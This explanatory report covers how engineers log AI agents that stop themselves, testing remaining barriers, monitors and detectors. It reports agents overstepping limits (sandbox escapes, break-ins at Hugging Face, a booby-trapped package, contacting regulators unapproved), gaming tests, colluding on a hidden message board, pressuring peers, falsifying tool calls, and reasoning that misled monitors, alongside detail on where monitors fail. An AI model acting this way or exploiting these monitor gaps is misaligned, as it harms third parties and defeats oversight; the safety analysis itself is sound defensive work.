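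*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 disclosures about AI systems, sorts its records by causal role, and in 380 of them the agent acted. That category includes cases in which a system makes the consequential request without a human choosing it, so it can contain both an agent that an attacker tricked and one that made its own plan. A log of stops needs to separate the two, because a better filter would help only with the first.

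An agent's own plan may still have causes outside the agent. According to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, OpenAI attributed one incident partly to impossible tasks in a test, and UK AISI described runs in which a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe no solution existed. Ezell and colleagues treat an agent's errors as the last in a series of causes that also includes its training, design and circumstances. Engineers can record that a plan was the agent's own and still correct the prompt that contributed to it.

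How far the run had gone before the stop helps to separate routine control from an emergency. An agent can discard an idea harmlessly, but a finished deletion script could still run by mistake, and an agent that has switched off a backup has already removed a protection. There is also less reason to rely on later stops, because momentum made models less likely to turn back in Anthropic's replays.

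How close the harm was depends on which barriers remained. A read-only account makes a deletion impossible, while a monitor only makes it less likely. Anthropic found that the classifiers supplied with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the attacks in its three main incidents. The same stop would therefore have been a less serious near miss in a product running those classifiers, although engineers need to test a barrier before relying on it this way.

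Together, the answers give a workable definition. A stop is a near miss if serious harm was possible and either an earlier safeguard had failed or the agent had begun to pursue the harmful course. Otherwise, it is an ordinary success. If harm or unauthorised access has already occurred, the event is an incident, even if it ended well.

### Six cases

| Case | Source of the hazard | How far the run had gone | Classification |
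|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot declines a harmful request | User | Request only | Success |
| An agent ignores a planted instruction | Planted text | Agent had read the instruction | Near miss if the agent could have carried it out |
| An agent considers a harmful option and rejects it | Agent | Reasoning only | Success if it only weighed the option; near miss if it had adopted it as a plan |
| An agent writes a destructive command and cancels it | Agent | Complete draft | Near miss if the command could have worked |
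| An agent begins a harmful step and reverses it | Agent | First step taken | Near miss if no harm or unauthorised access occurred; otherwise an incident |
| An agent refuses a harmless task | None | Request only | Neither; an error by the model |

The chatbot is the easiest case because no earlier safeguard had failed and the model never pursued the harmful course. *The Agent Incident Registry* similarly leaves out generic text-only jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to write forbidden text) unless a security or safety control failed. Some engineers would make an exception for requests such as detailed instructions for a nerve agent. If no filter checks the model's output, only the refusal prevents an answer that could do great damage.

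When an agent ignores planted instructions, whether that counts as a near miss depends mostly on what the agent could have done. Ezell and colleagues describe an attack in which testers put malicious instructions in an email and extracted sensitive information through the Microsoft 365 Copilot agent without the user's knowledge. If an agent with the same access had ignored the email, that would be a near miss. It would not be one if the agent could only summarise the email and had no way to send data out. Classification is disputed when an agent browses the open web all day and meets planted text as regularly as people meet spam. No filter could catch all of it, so one engineer might treat each planted text that gets through as a filter failure, while another might consider it part of normal working conditions.

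An option that an agent considers and rejects is the hardest of the six cases to classify. A careful engineer also thinks about deleting the old accounts before deciding against it, and an agent that never considered bad options would be poor at avoiding them. But adopting a plan is different from listing a possibility, and a chain of thought doesn't always show which the agent has done. "I could delete these accounts" might be either. The agent may also reverse its decision later. Mythos 5 published its package after reasoning that this was not okay. Engineers can therefore classify the event only once the run has ended, and even then two people could reasonably disagree about the same passage.

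A destructive command that an agent wrote and then cancelled is a much clearer case, because the draft shows that the agent had a definite plan. The dispute is over commands that would have failed anyway. If the shop's agent had a read-only account, the event doesn't meet the definition of a near miss. But the agent made the same mistake whether or not the account had full rights, so someone studying the model learns the same thing from the draft. The shop could reasonably leave the event out of its count of near misses while the model's developer investigates it.

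When an agent reverses a harmful step, the classification depends on what happened before the reversal. Switching off the shop's backup and restoring it in time is a near miss. But if the agent made a private file public for two minutes, somebody may have copied it, and restoring the setting can't undo that. Engineers may never find out whether anyone did, and then it remains disputed whether the event was a near miss or an incident. The agent must also stay within its authority when it tries to put things right. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* discusses a case from Anthropic's Claude 4 system card (a published safety report on the model) in which the agent contacted regulators and the media without its operator's approval. The paper classifies this as an unsanctioned effect of the agent's actions, not a safe stop.

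When an agent refuses a harmless task, there is no hazard, so the refusal is neither a safety success nor a near miss. In CCPS's terms, the agent had no valid signal to shut down. Ezell and colleagues note that rewarding models during training for declining malicious requests can also make them refuse too much.

Sometimes the stated reason for a refusal is wrong as well. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tested whether agents would blame safety rules when the real problem was a broken tool. Under neutral instructions, they did so in only 1 of 396 valid runs. In 56.6% of those runs, they presented the faulty result as a genuine finding that there was no data. An engineer who searched only for the wording of a refusal would have counted the one false safety refusal as a success.

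People can disagree about whether a task was harmless. A security engineer may ask an agent to attack the engineer's own server, and the agent may have no way to check who owns it. If the agent refuses, it has made a mistake from the engineer's point of view, but refusing may have been the right decision given the evidence it had.

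## How can one tell whether the model's judgment was the last barrier?

An engineer can judge how close the online shop came to losing its customer accounts by supposing that the agent had sent its deletion command, then checking every other barrier between the command and the customers.

### Following the command through

The test needs a specific action. If the agent had already written a command, the engineer can use that. If it refused before writing one, the engineer can use commands from any replays in which the model carries on.

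The engineer then checks the barriers one at a time:

1. Permissions: did the agent's account have the right to delete customer records? The engineer needs the rights as they stood during the run, because somebody may have changed them since.
2. Action check: some agent products include a program that examines each tool call before it runs. The engineer can show it the command and the transcript so far. If the check is itself an AI model, its verdict may vary, so the engineer should repeat this several times.
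3. Monitor: was a monitor running live, with the power to block the command, or would it have read the trajectory that night? A monitor that reads trajectories afterwards can't prevent a deletion that takes two seconds.
4. Sandbox: could the command have reached anything real? A harmless connection attempt from an identical setup will show this.
5. Human approval: would the software have asked anyone, and would that person have had enough time and information to say no?
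6. Undoing the damage: how much could the shop have recovered? The engineer can restore the latest backup to a spare machine and see what is missing.

None of these checks requires running the deletion on the live database.

Safety engineers often draw the answers as an event tree. The tree starts with the hazardous event and forks at each barrier, with one branch for the cases the barrier stops and another for the cases it lets through. Suppose the agent sends its command on 1,000 occasions, and the shop's barriers perform as follows (the figures are invented):

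- The account has full rights, so all 1,000 commands continue.
- The action check denies 600, and 400 continue.
- The live monitor blocks 200 of those, and 200 continue.
- There is no sandbox, so all 200 continue.
- The engineer on duty has to approve deletions and turns down 150, so 50 run.
- The backup restores the accounts in 45 cases. In the other 5, the shop loses them for good.

In this shop the agent's judgment was not the last barrier, because the other barriers would have stopped 95% of the commands without it. If the shop had no action check, monitor or approval step, the same tree would end with 1,000 deletions and 100 permanent losses. The agent's judgment would then be the last barrier against a deletion. A backup would limit the loss, but customers couldn't log in until somebody restored the data.

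The rate at each fork in the tree has to describe only the commands that reach it. The engineer on duty might turn down three-quarters of all bad deletion requests but a much smaller share of those that two automated checks have already passed, because those look harmless. If nobody has tested a barrier, the tree should show its rate as unknown.

### Anthropic's test of its own safeguards

During Anthropic's 2026 incidents, most of these forks were missing, so the model's judgment was the last barrier that Anthropic had in place.

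Other organisations had their own barriers. PyPI took less than an hour to remove Claude Mythos 5's booby-trapped package. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies, which install new packages in sandboxes to inspect them. These barriers limited the damage, but the model still got into one company's live database.

Anthropic then tested whether its own safeguards would have caught the three main incidents if they had been running.

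| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
| Action check in Claude Code | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 7% of actions | Would have denied 55% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions; would probably have missed the incident | Would have flagged the incident, but probably only because the model stated the harm | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |

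The cyber classifiers screen for hacking of any kind, and they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. When they scored only the model's actions, they still flagged more than 40% of turns in each run, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. But Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in legitimate hacking tests, because they would end those too, so an engineer can't count them as a barrier there.

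Anthropic also reports that its live monitors reliably catch sandbox escapes. But it built the monitors only recently, and a better test would be an incident its engineers had not yet seen.

The action check comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its auto mode, a classifier checks each proposed action before it runs, unless a rule already allows it. If the classifier denies the action, the agent sees the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, the software asks the user what to do.

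The share of actions denied therefore differs from the chance of stopping the attack, which also depends on what the agent does after a denial. To see what the agents would do, Anthropic replayed the runs from some of the points where the check would have denied an action. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was denied again. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company but kept looking around. The research model rarely continued its attack.

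Given that last result, the research model would probably have given up at its first denial. If denials fell at random, a 7% rate would have produced one after about 14 actions on average. Yet Anthropic concludes that the check might not have reliably prevented harm. The 7% average doesn't show whether the check would have denied the break-in or only minor steps before and after it.

A person would also have been less likely to find out. If each denial were independent, three consecutive actions would all be denied 29% of the time at Mythos 5's rate, but about 0.03% of the time at the research model's rate. Real denials probably cluster, so the second figure may be too low. Still, of the three runs, the check was weakest in the one that the model itself ended.

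### When the backup depends on the model

The offline monitor reads trajectories after the event. Anthropic designed it mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but it also covers unusually reckless actions. It would have flagged the research model's run. That it would have done so looks like good evidence of a second barrier.

Anthropic found that the monitor would probably have missed the run if the model hadn't identified the harm in its output. The monitor didn't flag the model's tool calls or their results. Anthropic suggests that the harm may be hard to recognize from the transcript alone.

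The monitor was supposed to help when the model's judgment failed, but in this run it depended on that judgment. If the model had not recognised that the company was real, it would have continued the attack, and its reasoning would have contained no statement of harm for the monitor to find. An engineer who counted the monitor as a separate barrier would count the same recognition twice, once for the model stopping and once for the alarm.

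Besides running the monitor on the original transcript, the engineer should test it on replays in which the model carried on, especially those in which it never noticed that anything was wrong. Those are the cases in which the shop, or the outside company, would need the monitor.

### One cause, two failures

A common-cause failure, in engineering, is one in which a single cause defeats two or more barriers. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, that cause opens holes in several slices at once, so the holes line up far more often than they would by chance.

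Suppose a model fails to stop in 5% of dangerous situations, and a monitor misses 10% of the harmful actions it checks. If the two fail independently, harm gets past both the model and the monitor in 5% × 10% = 0.5% of those situations.

Suppose that whatever misleads the model also defeats the monitor in 40% of the model's failures. Those cases make up 5% × 40% = 2% of situations. The model also fails in another 3% of situations, and the monitor misses the usual 10% of those, which adds 0.3%. Both therefore fail in 2.3% of situations, more than four times the figure for independent failures. The monitor's miss rate is still 10% in ordinary tests, but it misses 46% of the cases in which the model has failed.

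The same assumptions show which improvements would help:

| Barriers | Harmful actions that get through in 10,000 dangerous situations |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 500 |
| Model and monitor, failing independently | 50 |
| Model and monitor, with 40% of the model's failures shared | 230 |
| The same, plus a second monitor with the same weakness | 203 |
| The same model and first monitor, plus an independent check that misses 10% | 23 |

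The second monitor adds little because it also misses 200 of the 230 cases. Making the first monitor ten times better on all other cases would also leave 203 missed. An independent check of ordinary quality helps far more than either.

The 40% figure is only an example, but the 2026 incidents include several common-cause failures. In Anthropic's tests, a single configuration error removed one barrier and weakened the next. It opened the sandbox and made the prompt's assurance of no internet access false, and the models then reasoned from that assurance.

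The action check may have shared a different error with the research model, which had mistaken its real targets for part of a hacking exercise. The check was instructed not to block the exercise's intended activities, and Anthropic suspects that this run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can make the same mistake as the model. Mythos 5's reasoning described the internet as simulated, and the offline monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Anthropic says it is working to make the monitor more robust.

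### Seven hundred agents

Each example so far has involved one agent. In July 2026, OpenAI was running at least tens of thousands of agents at once in ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure what the models could do. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but the isolation failed. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

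METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of these ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

Most were looking for clues about how the test was scored so that they could find ways to cheat. Many had tasks that appeared impossible. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

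Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. METR gives no total for refusals. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that some agents "walked away" from the group, without giving a number. METR does report that of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it, so at most 53 did not. Some of those may have been busy with something else.

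The objections that METR and ITPro describe had little effect on the attack:

- One agent decided that another's activity on Hugging Face was malicious and stayed out of it. The attack continued without that agent.
- An agent that could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines decided not to, citing ethical risks. It continued to explore the company's systems with credentials it had no right to use.
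- An agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. Judging by its name on the board, the agent that objected was the same one that had found working Hugging Face credentials for the group.
- Some agents asked whether the plan to take a dataset was within the scope of their task, and one suggested that they needed permission. Another replied that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but pointed to the goal of finding a solution. The intrusion then expanded.

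Of these objections, only the veto clearly changed another agent's behaviour, and it blocked one method rather than the attack itself. Agents also didn't always have a real chance to veto a step. In another case, an agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did.

No agent alerted a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered doing so, but none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. A refusal that reached OpenAI's staff might have triggered another barrier. Instead, each refusal removed only one agent, and the rest could continue.

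Agents also put pressure on one another. One had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own chance of passing the test, then tried to delay for two hours. Another urged it to keep its promise because the results would "save hundreds", and the first agent apparently gave in. It hesitated over its own task, not over harm to Hugging Face, but the case shows that an agent may abandon a decision to pause under pressure from other agents. Another agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its intended scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

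### Why one refusal protects so little

A permission check and a monitor can work in series, so that a harmful command has to get past both. Agents working in parallel don't protect a target this way, because each can cause the harm independently. The target is safe only if all of them hold back.

If each of 700 agents independently refuses 99% of the time, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.99^700, or about 0.09%. The chance that at least one proceeds is therefore about 99.9%, and on average seven will.

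| How often each agent refuses | Average number of the 700 that proceed | Chance that at least one proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7 | 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 99.99% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 99.999% | 0.007 | 0.7% |

So a refusal rate that sounds excellent for one agent is poor protection against a large group. One agent can also do more damage when it can share what it finds. On the message board, hundreds of agents adopted one agent's discovery within hours.

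The agents in the Hugging Face attack were not independent, however, because nearly all ran on the same model, had similar tasks and could read the same messages. If their behaviour were fully shared, all 700 would refuse in 99% of situations and all 700 would proceed in the other 1%. Each agent would still refuse 99% of the time. The chance of any attack would fall from 99.9% to 1%, but an attack would involve all 700 agents instead of about seven. More than 90% of the established agents joined the real attack, so it looked much more like this case than like one with independent agents.

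The barrier test shows that the judgment of the agent that stayed out wasn't the last barrier protecting Hugging Face. If the agent had joined, the company would have faced one more attacker among about 700, and the agent's refusal had no effect on what the others did. The refusal was still the right decision, and engineers may learn something from the agent's reasoning. But logging it as a near miss for Hugging Face would be wrong, because the company had an incident, and the refusal belongs in the record of that incident.

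### How independent can barriers be?

OpenAI concluded that every security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" to prevent, detect and limit attacks, and warned against assuming that any single control is fully robust. Before the incident, many of its research workloads relied on one shared internal service, which became a weak point for all of them. OpenAI is now placing one set of network restrictions around each high-risk sandbox and another around the wider group of machines, so that the second should still work if the first fails.

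People are part of this chain too. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test that was using the shared service as a message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. In the event tree, the monitor worked, but the human decision after it let the activity continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause a run after the most serious alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

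OpenAI also ran its own version of the barrier test. It says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. These results are encouraging, but many of the agents wrote openly that they were cheating or going beyond their task. Such monitoring would be less useful for a model like Mythos 5, which described its actions as harmless in its reasoning.

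Monitors also need an accurate record. METR found that agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts it examined, although all the cases it found were small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. If an agent could change those logs, every monitor relying on them could fail at once.

One objection to OpenAI's advice is that full independence is rarely attainable. One company usually chooses the model, the monitor and the sandbox, and the same engineers may configure all three on the same machines and under the same deadline. The monitor may be closely related to the model it checks, and a person asked for approval often relies on an AI-written summary.

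METR's investigation shows how hard this is to avoid. Its staff had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. The same model had powered some of the attacking agents. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that the model had misled the staff. But METR also says the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help.

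The objection is right about full independence, but partial independence is still worth having. In the earlier example, reducing the shared failures from 40% to 10% would cut the harmful actions that get through from 230 to 95. A read-only database account also helps because it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the agent's reasoning. It can fail if an engineer sets the wrong permissions, but not because the agent has a persuasive explanation for deleting the accounts.

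Engineers can measure how much two barriers overlap by collecting cases in which the model failed to stop and counting how many the monitor also missed. In the example, that count would reveal the 46% miss rate that ordinary tests had hidden. Until they have done this, it is safer to treat a model and a monitor that relies on the model's reasoning as a single barrier.

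## How are stops found and recorded in agent logs?

Engineers need to know that an agent stopped before they can check which other barriers could have prevented the harm. A cancelled deletion leaves no damage or customer complaint to alert them, and a company that runs a million agents a week can't have people read every trajectory. Companies use software instead, but engineers usually design it to find harm, and a run in which the agent stopped in time may contain none.

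### What the label "safe" covers

Researchers test such software on benchmarks of trajectories, each labeled with the correct verdict. The verdict is often a single word for the whole run. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, used six benchmarks with 9,487 trajectories and treated a run as unsafe if any step was unsafe.

These verdicts hide both early and late stops. If the shop's agent drafts a deletion and then cancels it, the run will usually count as safe, just like a run in which the agent only looked up a delivery date. A run in which the agent halts after deleting 2,000 accounts counts as unsafe, just like one in which it deletes all 41,000.

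For one of the six benchmarks, Jiao and Anderson had two models work on banking, travel and office tasks, and in some runs they planted malicious instructions in the data that the tools returned. A run was labeled unsafe if the agent completed the planted task. The 1,706 safe runs therefore include runs with no attack, runs in which the agent read the instruction and ignored it, and any in which it tried to obey and failed. Only the second group contains stops, but all three have the same label.

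Jiao and Anderson's own detector uses the numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads a trajectory. It takes the numbers from one layer, multiplies each by a weight learned from labelled runs, and converts the sum into a probability that the run is unsafe. Across the six benchmarks, it scored 80.7 on average, compared with 62.3 for the best existing open detector, and a refined version scored 86.2. The score is a form of F1, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. On benchmarks left out of its training, the refined version led by only 65.7 to 61.1.

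The detector can also produce a probability score after each step. In one run, a patient asked an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent changed them without authorisation. The score had already reached 0.81 after the patient's request, before the agent acted. Jiao and Anderson note that the same evidence appears in runs that end in a refusal and are labelled safe. They say the hard part of live monitoring is to avoid "stopping an agent that was about to do the right thing".

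A high score followed by a safe ending is a false alarm if the goal is to block harm, but it could point to a stop. It could also mean only that the user asked about something sensitive and the agent handled it well. Jiao and Anderson didn't test whether the detector can find stops, and their labels don't mark where an agent stopped.

### Labelling each step

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) assess the risk after every step. They had Claude Sonnet carry out 40 office and technical tasks in a simulated environment, which produced 357 runs with 2,947 steps. For each step they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and how reversible its actions were. Twelve rules turn these facts into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. An agent that has read a confidential customer file is at the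 mild level. If it then sends an email outside the company, it reaches the violated level.

Dhodapkar and Pishori then counted how often agents moved between levels and used the rates to predict violations. An agent at the mild level had a 13% chance of a violation on its next step. The chance within five steps, including routes through the elevated and critical levels, was about 46%. The monitor uses separate rates for each kind of task because all 100 runs on research and communication tasks ended in a violation, compared with 4 of 90 on system administration.

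Of 72 test runs, 38 ended in a violation. The monitor flagged 36 of those (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and also flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). An AI judge that looked at each step separately flagged 52.6% of the runs with violations and 38.2% of the safe runs.

The four false alarms might include stops. An agent could have read sensitive data and planned to email it, then decided not to. But the method has almost no way to represent such a decision, because the records of data read and tools used can only grow, and in the published rates no agent moves to a lower level. This is also why Dhodapkar and Pishori calculate that every agent would eventually commit a violation if it ran for long enough.

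The method can count a successful self-correction as a violation, because it records that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not what the email contained. Dhodapkar and Pishori warn that in some of their recorded violations, the agent may have properly removed the sensitive parts first.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify the step where a run went wrong and name the mistake. Its 596 runs average 24 steps and involve no attacker, so any danger comes from the agent's own errors. The researchers made most of the risky runs by inserting one to three errors, such as transferring money without checking the recipient, into safe runs. Across the collection, 978 steps are marked as risky.

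| Task | Best model's score | Trained people's score |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the whole run is unsafe | 80 | 91 |
| Find the risky steps and choose among five broad types of error | 46 | 82 |
| Find the risky steps and choose among twelve exact types | 37 | 73 |

These are again F1 scores out of 100, and an answer counted as correct if it was within three steps of the right place. The people's scores show that the task can be done, so the models' low scores on the last two rows reflect a real weakness.

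Wang and colleagues also cut off each unsafe run after its first risky action and mixed the shortened runs with openings of safe runs. The best model's score fell to 64, and most models tended to label the dangerous openings safe. This test is closer to searching for stops, because the model has to recognise that an agent is heading for harm before any harm occurs. Real logs are probably harder still, because *HINTBench* includes only those of 1,147 candidate runs that all three reviewers accepted.

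Neither collection labels the step where an agent stopped itself. Researchers who already label thousands of steps could add that label with fairly little extra work, and then measure how many stops a monitor finds.

### Counting the agents that quit

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) measured one kind of stop directly. It tested 12 models on 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates the tools. The users' requests were harmless but left out something important. In one, the user wants all their Bitcoin sent to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

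The researchers ran every task with three different prompts. The standard prompt didn't mention quitting, the second allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the strictest required it to quit in certain situations, such as when it couldn't rule out bad consequences from any available action or needed more information to act safely. In the Bitcoin example, the agent guessed an address and sent the money under the first two prompts. Under the strictest, it quit and asked the user which address was right.

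An AI judge scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Across the 12 models, the strictest prompt raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Permission to quit without instructions on when to do so raised safety by only 0.17. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Safety, standard prompt | Safety, strictest prompt | Helpfulness, standard prompt | Helpfulness, strictest prompt | Tasks quit under strictest prompt |
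|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

The last column is a true count of stops, which most benchmarks lack. A high count doesn't necessarily mean a safer agent. GPT-5, for example, quit only 12% of its tasks but had the second-highest safety score of the 12 models.

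The count also doesn't show what each stop prevented. The judge considered only tool calls the agent had carried out, so an agent that quit just before a disastrous transfer could get the same score of 3 as one that quit a task it would have done safely. Bonagiri and colleagues could investigate this with their existing data, because each model also attempted every task under the standard prompt. If the agent sent the Bitcoin to a guessed address in the standard-prompt run, quitting in the other run probably prevented a loss.

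The results don't include quit rates for the standard prompt. Those rates would be the most relevant to a log of near misses, because nobody had invited the agent to stop.

Later evidence from Anthropic's 2026 incidents supports the idea that agents need a way to end a task. Anthropic replayed its research model's run with an added command that would end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed. In replays that started when the model discovered its target was offline, it always gave up within four turns. In replays that started later, when it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. Such a command therefore seems to work best if the agent is told about it early.

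The incident with the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 is a reason to log failed attempts to stop as well. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised that the task was impossible and tried to abort, but a configuration error in Anthropic's test software made the command fail. The model tried to abort seven more times during the run, and also broke into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information. If the first failed attempt had triggered an alert, somebody could have ended the run before the break-in.

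OpenAI has since tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. These results don't show how Astra's runs ended. The model might have reported that the task was impossible, or it might have started towards an outside system and turned back. Only the second case would belong in a log of near misses.

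### Anthropic's search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for its 2026 incidents shows how difficult it is to find rare events in real logs. It took place in several stages:

1. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. This uncovered three incidents.
2. In August, staff were assembling transcripts for METR when they found a set with internet access that the July search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January.
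3. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%).
4. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million. It found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The July search missed the fourth incident because the relevant transcripts weren't in the set that Anthropic scanned. A better reviewer of that set would have missed it too. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to find the transcripts because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

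Finding all four incidents again is encouraging but weak evidence that the search is reliable. A search that catches only half of incidents would find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

Anthropic doesn't report a number of stops, and its search wasn't designed to count them. The initial scan would have dropped any run that showed no sign of internet access, even one in which an agent nearly deleted an internal database. A run in which an agent found a stranger's login page and then turned back might have been among the 9.2 million runs, but it wouldn't appear in the published result because it would have been less severe than the known incidents. To count such runs, Anthropic would also have to prompt the reviewing model to check, for example, whether the agent had begun or planned something harmful and then stopped.

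### How OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their own agents

Both companies also monitor their internal agents routinely. OpenAI's monitor processed tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in its first five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. No real conversation triggered its most serious alert, which covers rare events such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many because staff were testing the system.

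OpenAI also compared the monitor's alerts with the problems employees had reported separately, and the monitor had flagged all of them. Employees are an independent source, so this is a useful check on the monitor, but it is a weaker check for stops because employees are more likely to report an agent that did something alarming than one that quietly cancelled a command.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. In very long runs, staff saw kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access. It added monitoring of whole trajectories, new tests and more control for users before restoring limited access.

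Anthropic's monitoring had a different gap. The company reports that before the incidents came to light, it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests ended. A company that reviews 5% of its runs, for example, will miss about 95% of its stops however good the reviewer is. Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents.

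Anthropic has also introduced live blocking. When the monitor blocks an action and ends the task, nobody finds out whether the agent would have stopped itself a few steps later. Preventing the harm is worth losing that information, but engineers who calculate how often agents stop themselves should record the outcome of a blocked run as unknown. They can replay the run in a simulation if they need to know more.

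Engineers also have to decide whether the monitor should read the agent's reasoning. Claude Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's offline monitor. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. In the research model's run, the same change would probably have hidden the passages that the monitor flagged. To catch both kinds of run, an engineer can run the monitor on each trajectory twice, once with the reasoning and once without it.

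Human reviewers can also dismiss correct flags. Anthropic found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. Reviewers of possible stops would face even more pressure to dismiss flags, because most of the ones they see will be false.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose a company's agents complete one million runs, of which 100 contain a stop worth logging. A monitor detects 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other runs. It flags 90 runs correctly and 9,999 wrongly, so fewer than 1% of the 10,089 flagged runs contain a stop worth logging.

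The company can add a second stage that examines only the flagged runs. Suppose this stage keeps 95% of the real stops and 1% of the false alarms.

| | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Real stops | 90 | 85.5 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are real | 0.9% | 46% |
| Time to read every flag, at ten minutes each | 1,680 hours | 31 hours |

The first stage performs so badly because stops are rare. If 10,000 of the million runs contained one, the same monitor would correctly flag 9,000 of them and raise 9,900 false alarms, so 48% of its flags would be real. An engineer could reach that percentage by counting every small self-correction as a stop, but the 100 important stops would then be hard to find among thousands of trivial ones.

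The second stage may also do worse than the figures in the table. Every false alarm that reaches it is a run the first monitor misclassified, and a similar model may make the same mistakes. If the second stage keeps 10% of these false alarms instead of 1%, the share of real stops among the runs it keeps falls from 46% to 8%.

Together, the two stages also miss 14 or 15 of the 100 real stops. Reading a random sample of unflagged runs will rarely reveal this, because the first stage leaves about 10 stops among 990,000 unflagged runs, and a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing one. The company would learn more by planting runs with known stops among the real ones and counting how many get through both stages.

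### A log entry, field by field

After a reviewer confirms a stop, the log entry should let someone who never saw the run judge how serious it was. The example below is for the online shop's agent, and its details are invented.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the hazard | A user, planted text or the agent's own plan, and anything that contributed | The agent's own plan. The engineer's prompt mentioned a test copy, but the connection settings pointed to the live database. |
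| Point reached | How far the run had gone | The agent had written a complete command in its chain of thought but had not sent it. |
| Pending action | The exact next action, if there was one | Delete 41,000 accounts from the live customer database. |
| Worst plausible harm | What the action could have done with the access the agent had | Permanent loss of 41,000 customers' accounts and order histories. |
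| Stated reason for stopping | The agent's own words | "This is the live server, not the test copy." |
| Remaining barriers | Every other barrier, with the result of a test | Permissions: full rights. Action check: none. Monitor: reads runs overnight, too late to help. Sandbox: none. Human approval: none. Backup: failed to restore on a spare machine. |
| Resampled stop rate | The number of replays, where they began and how many stopped | 164 of 200 replays stopped (82%), starting just before the agent rechecked the server's name. |
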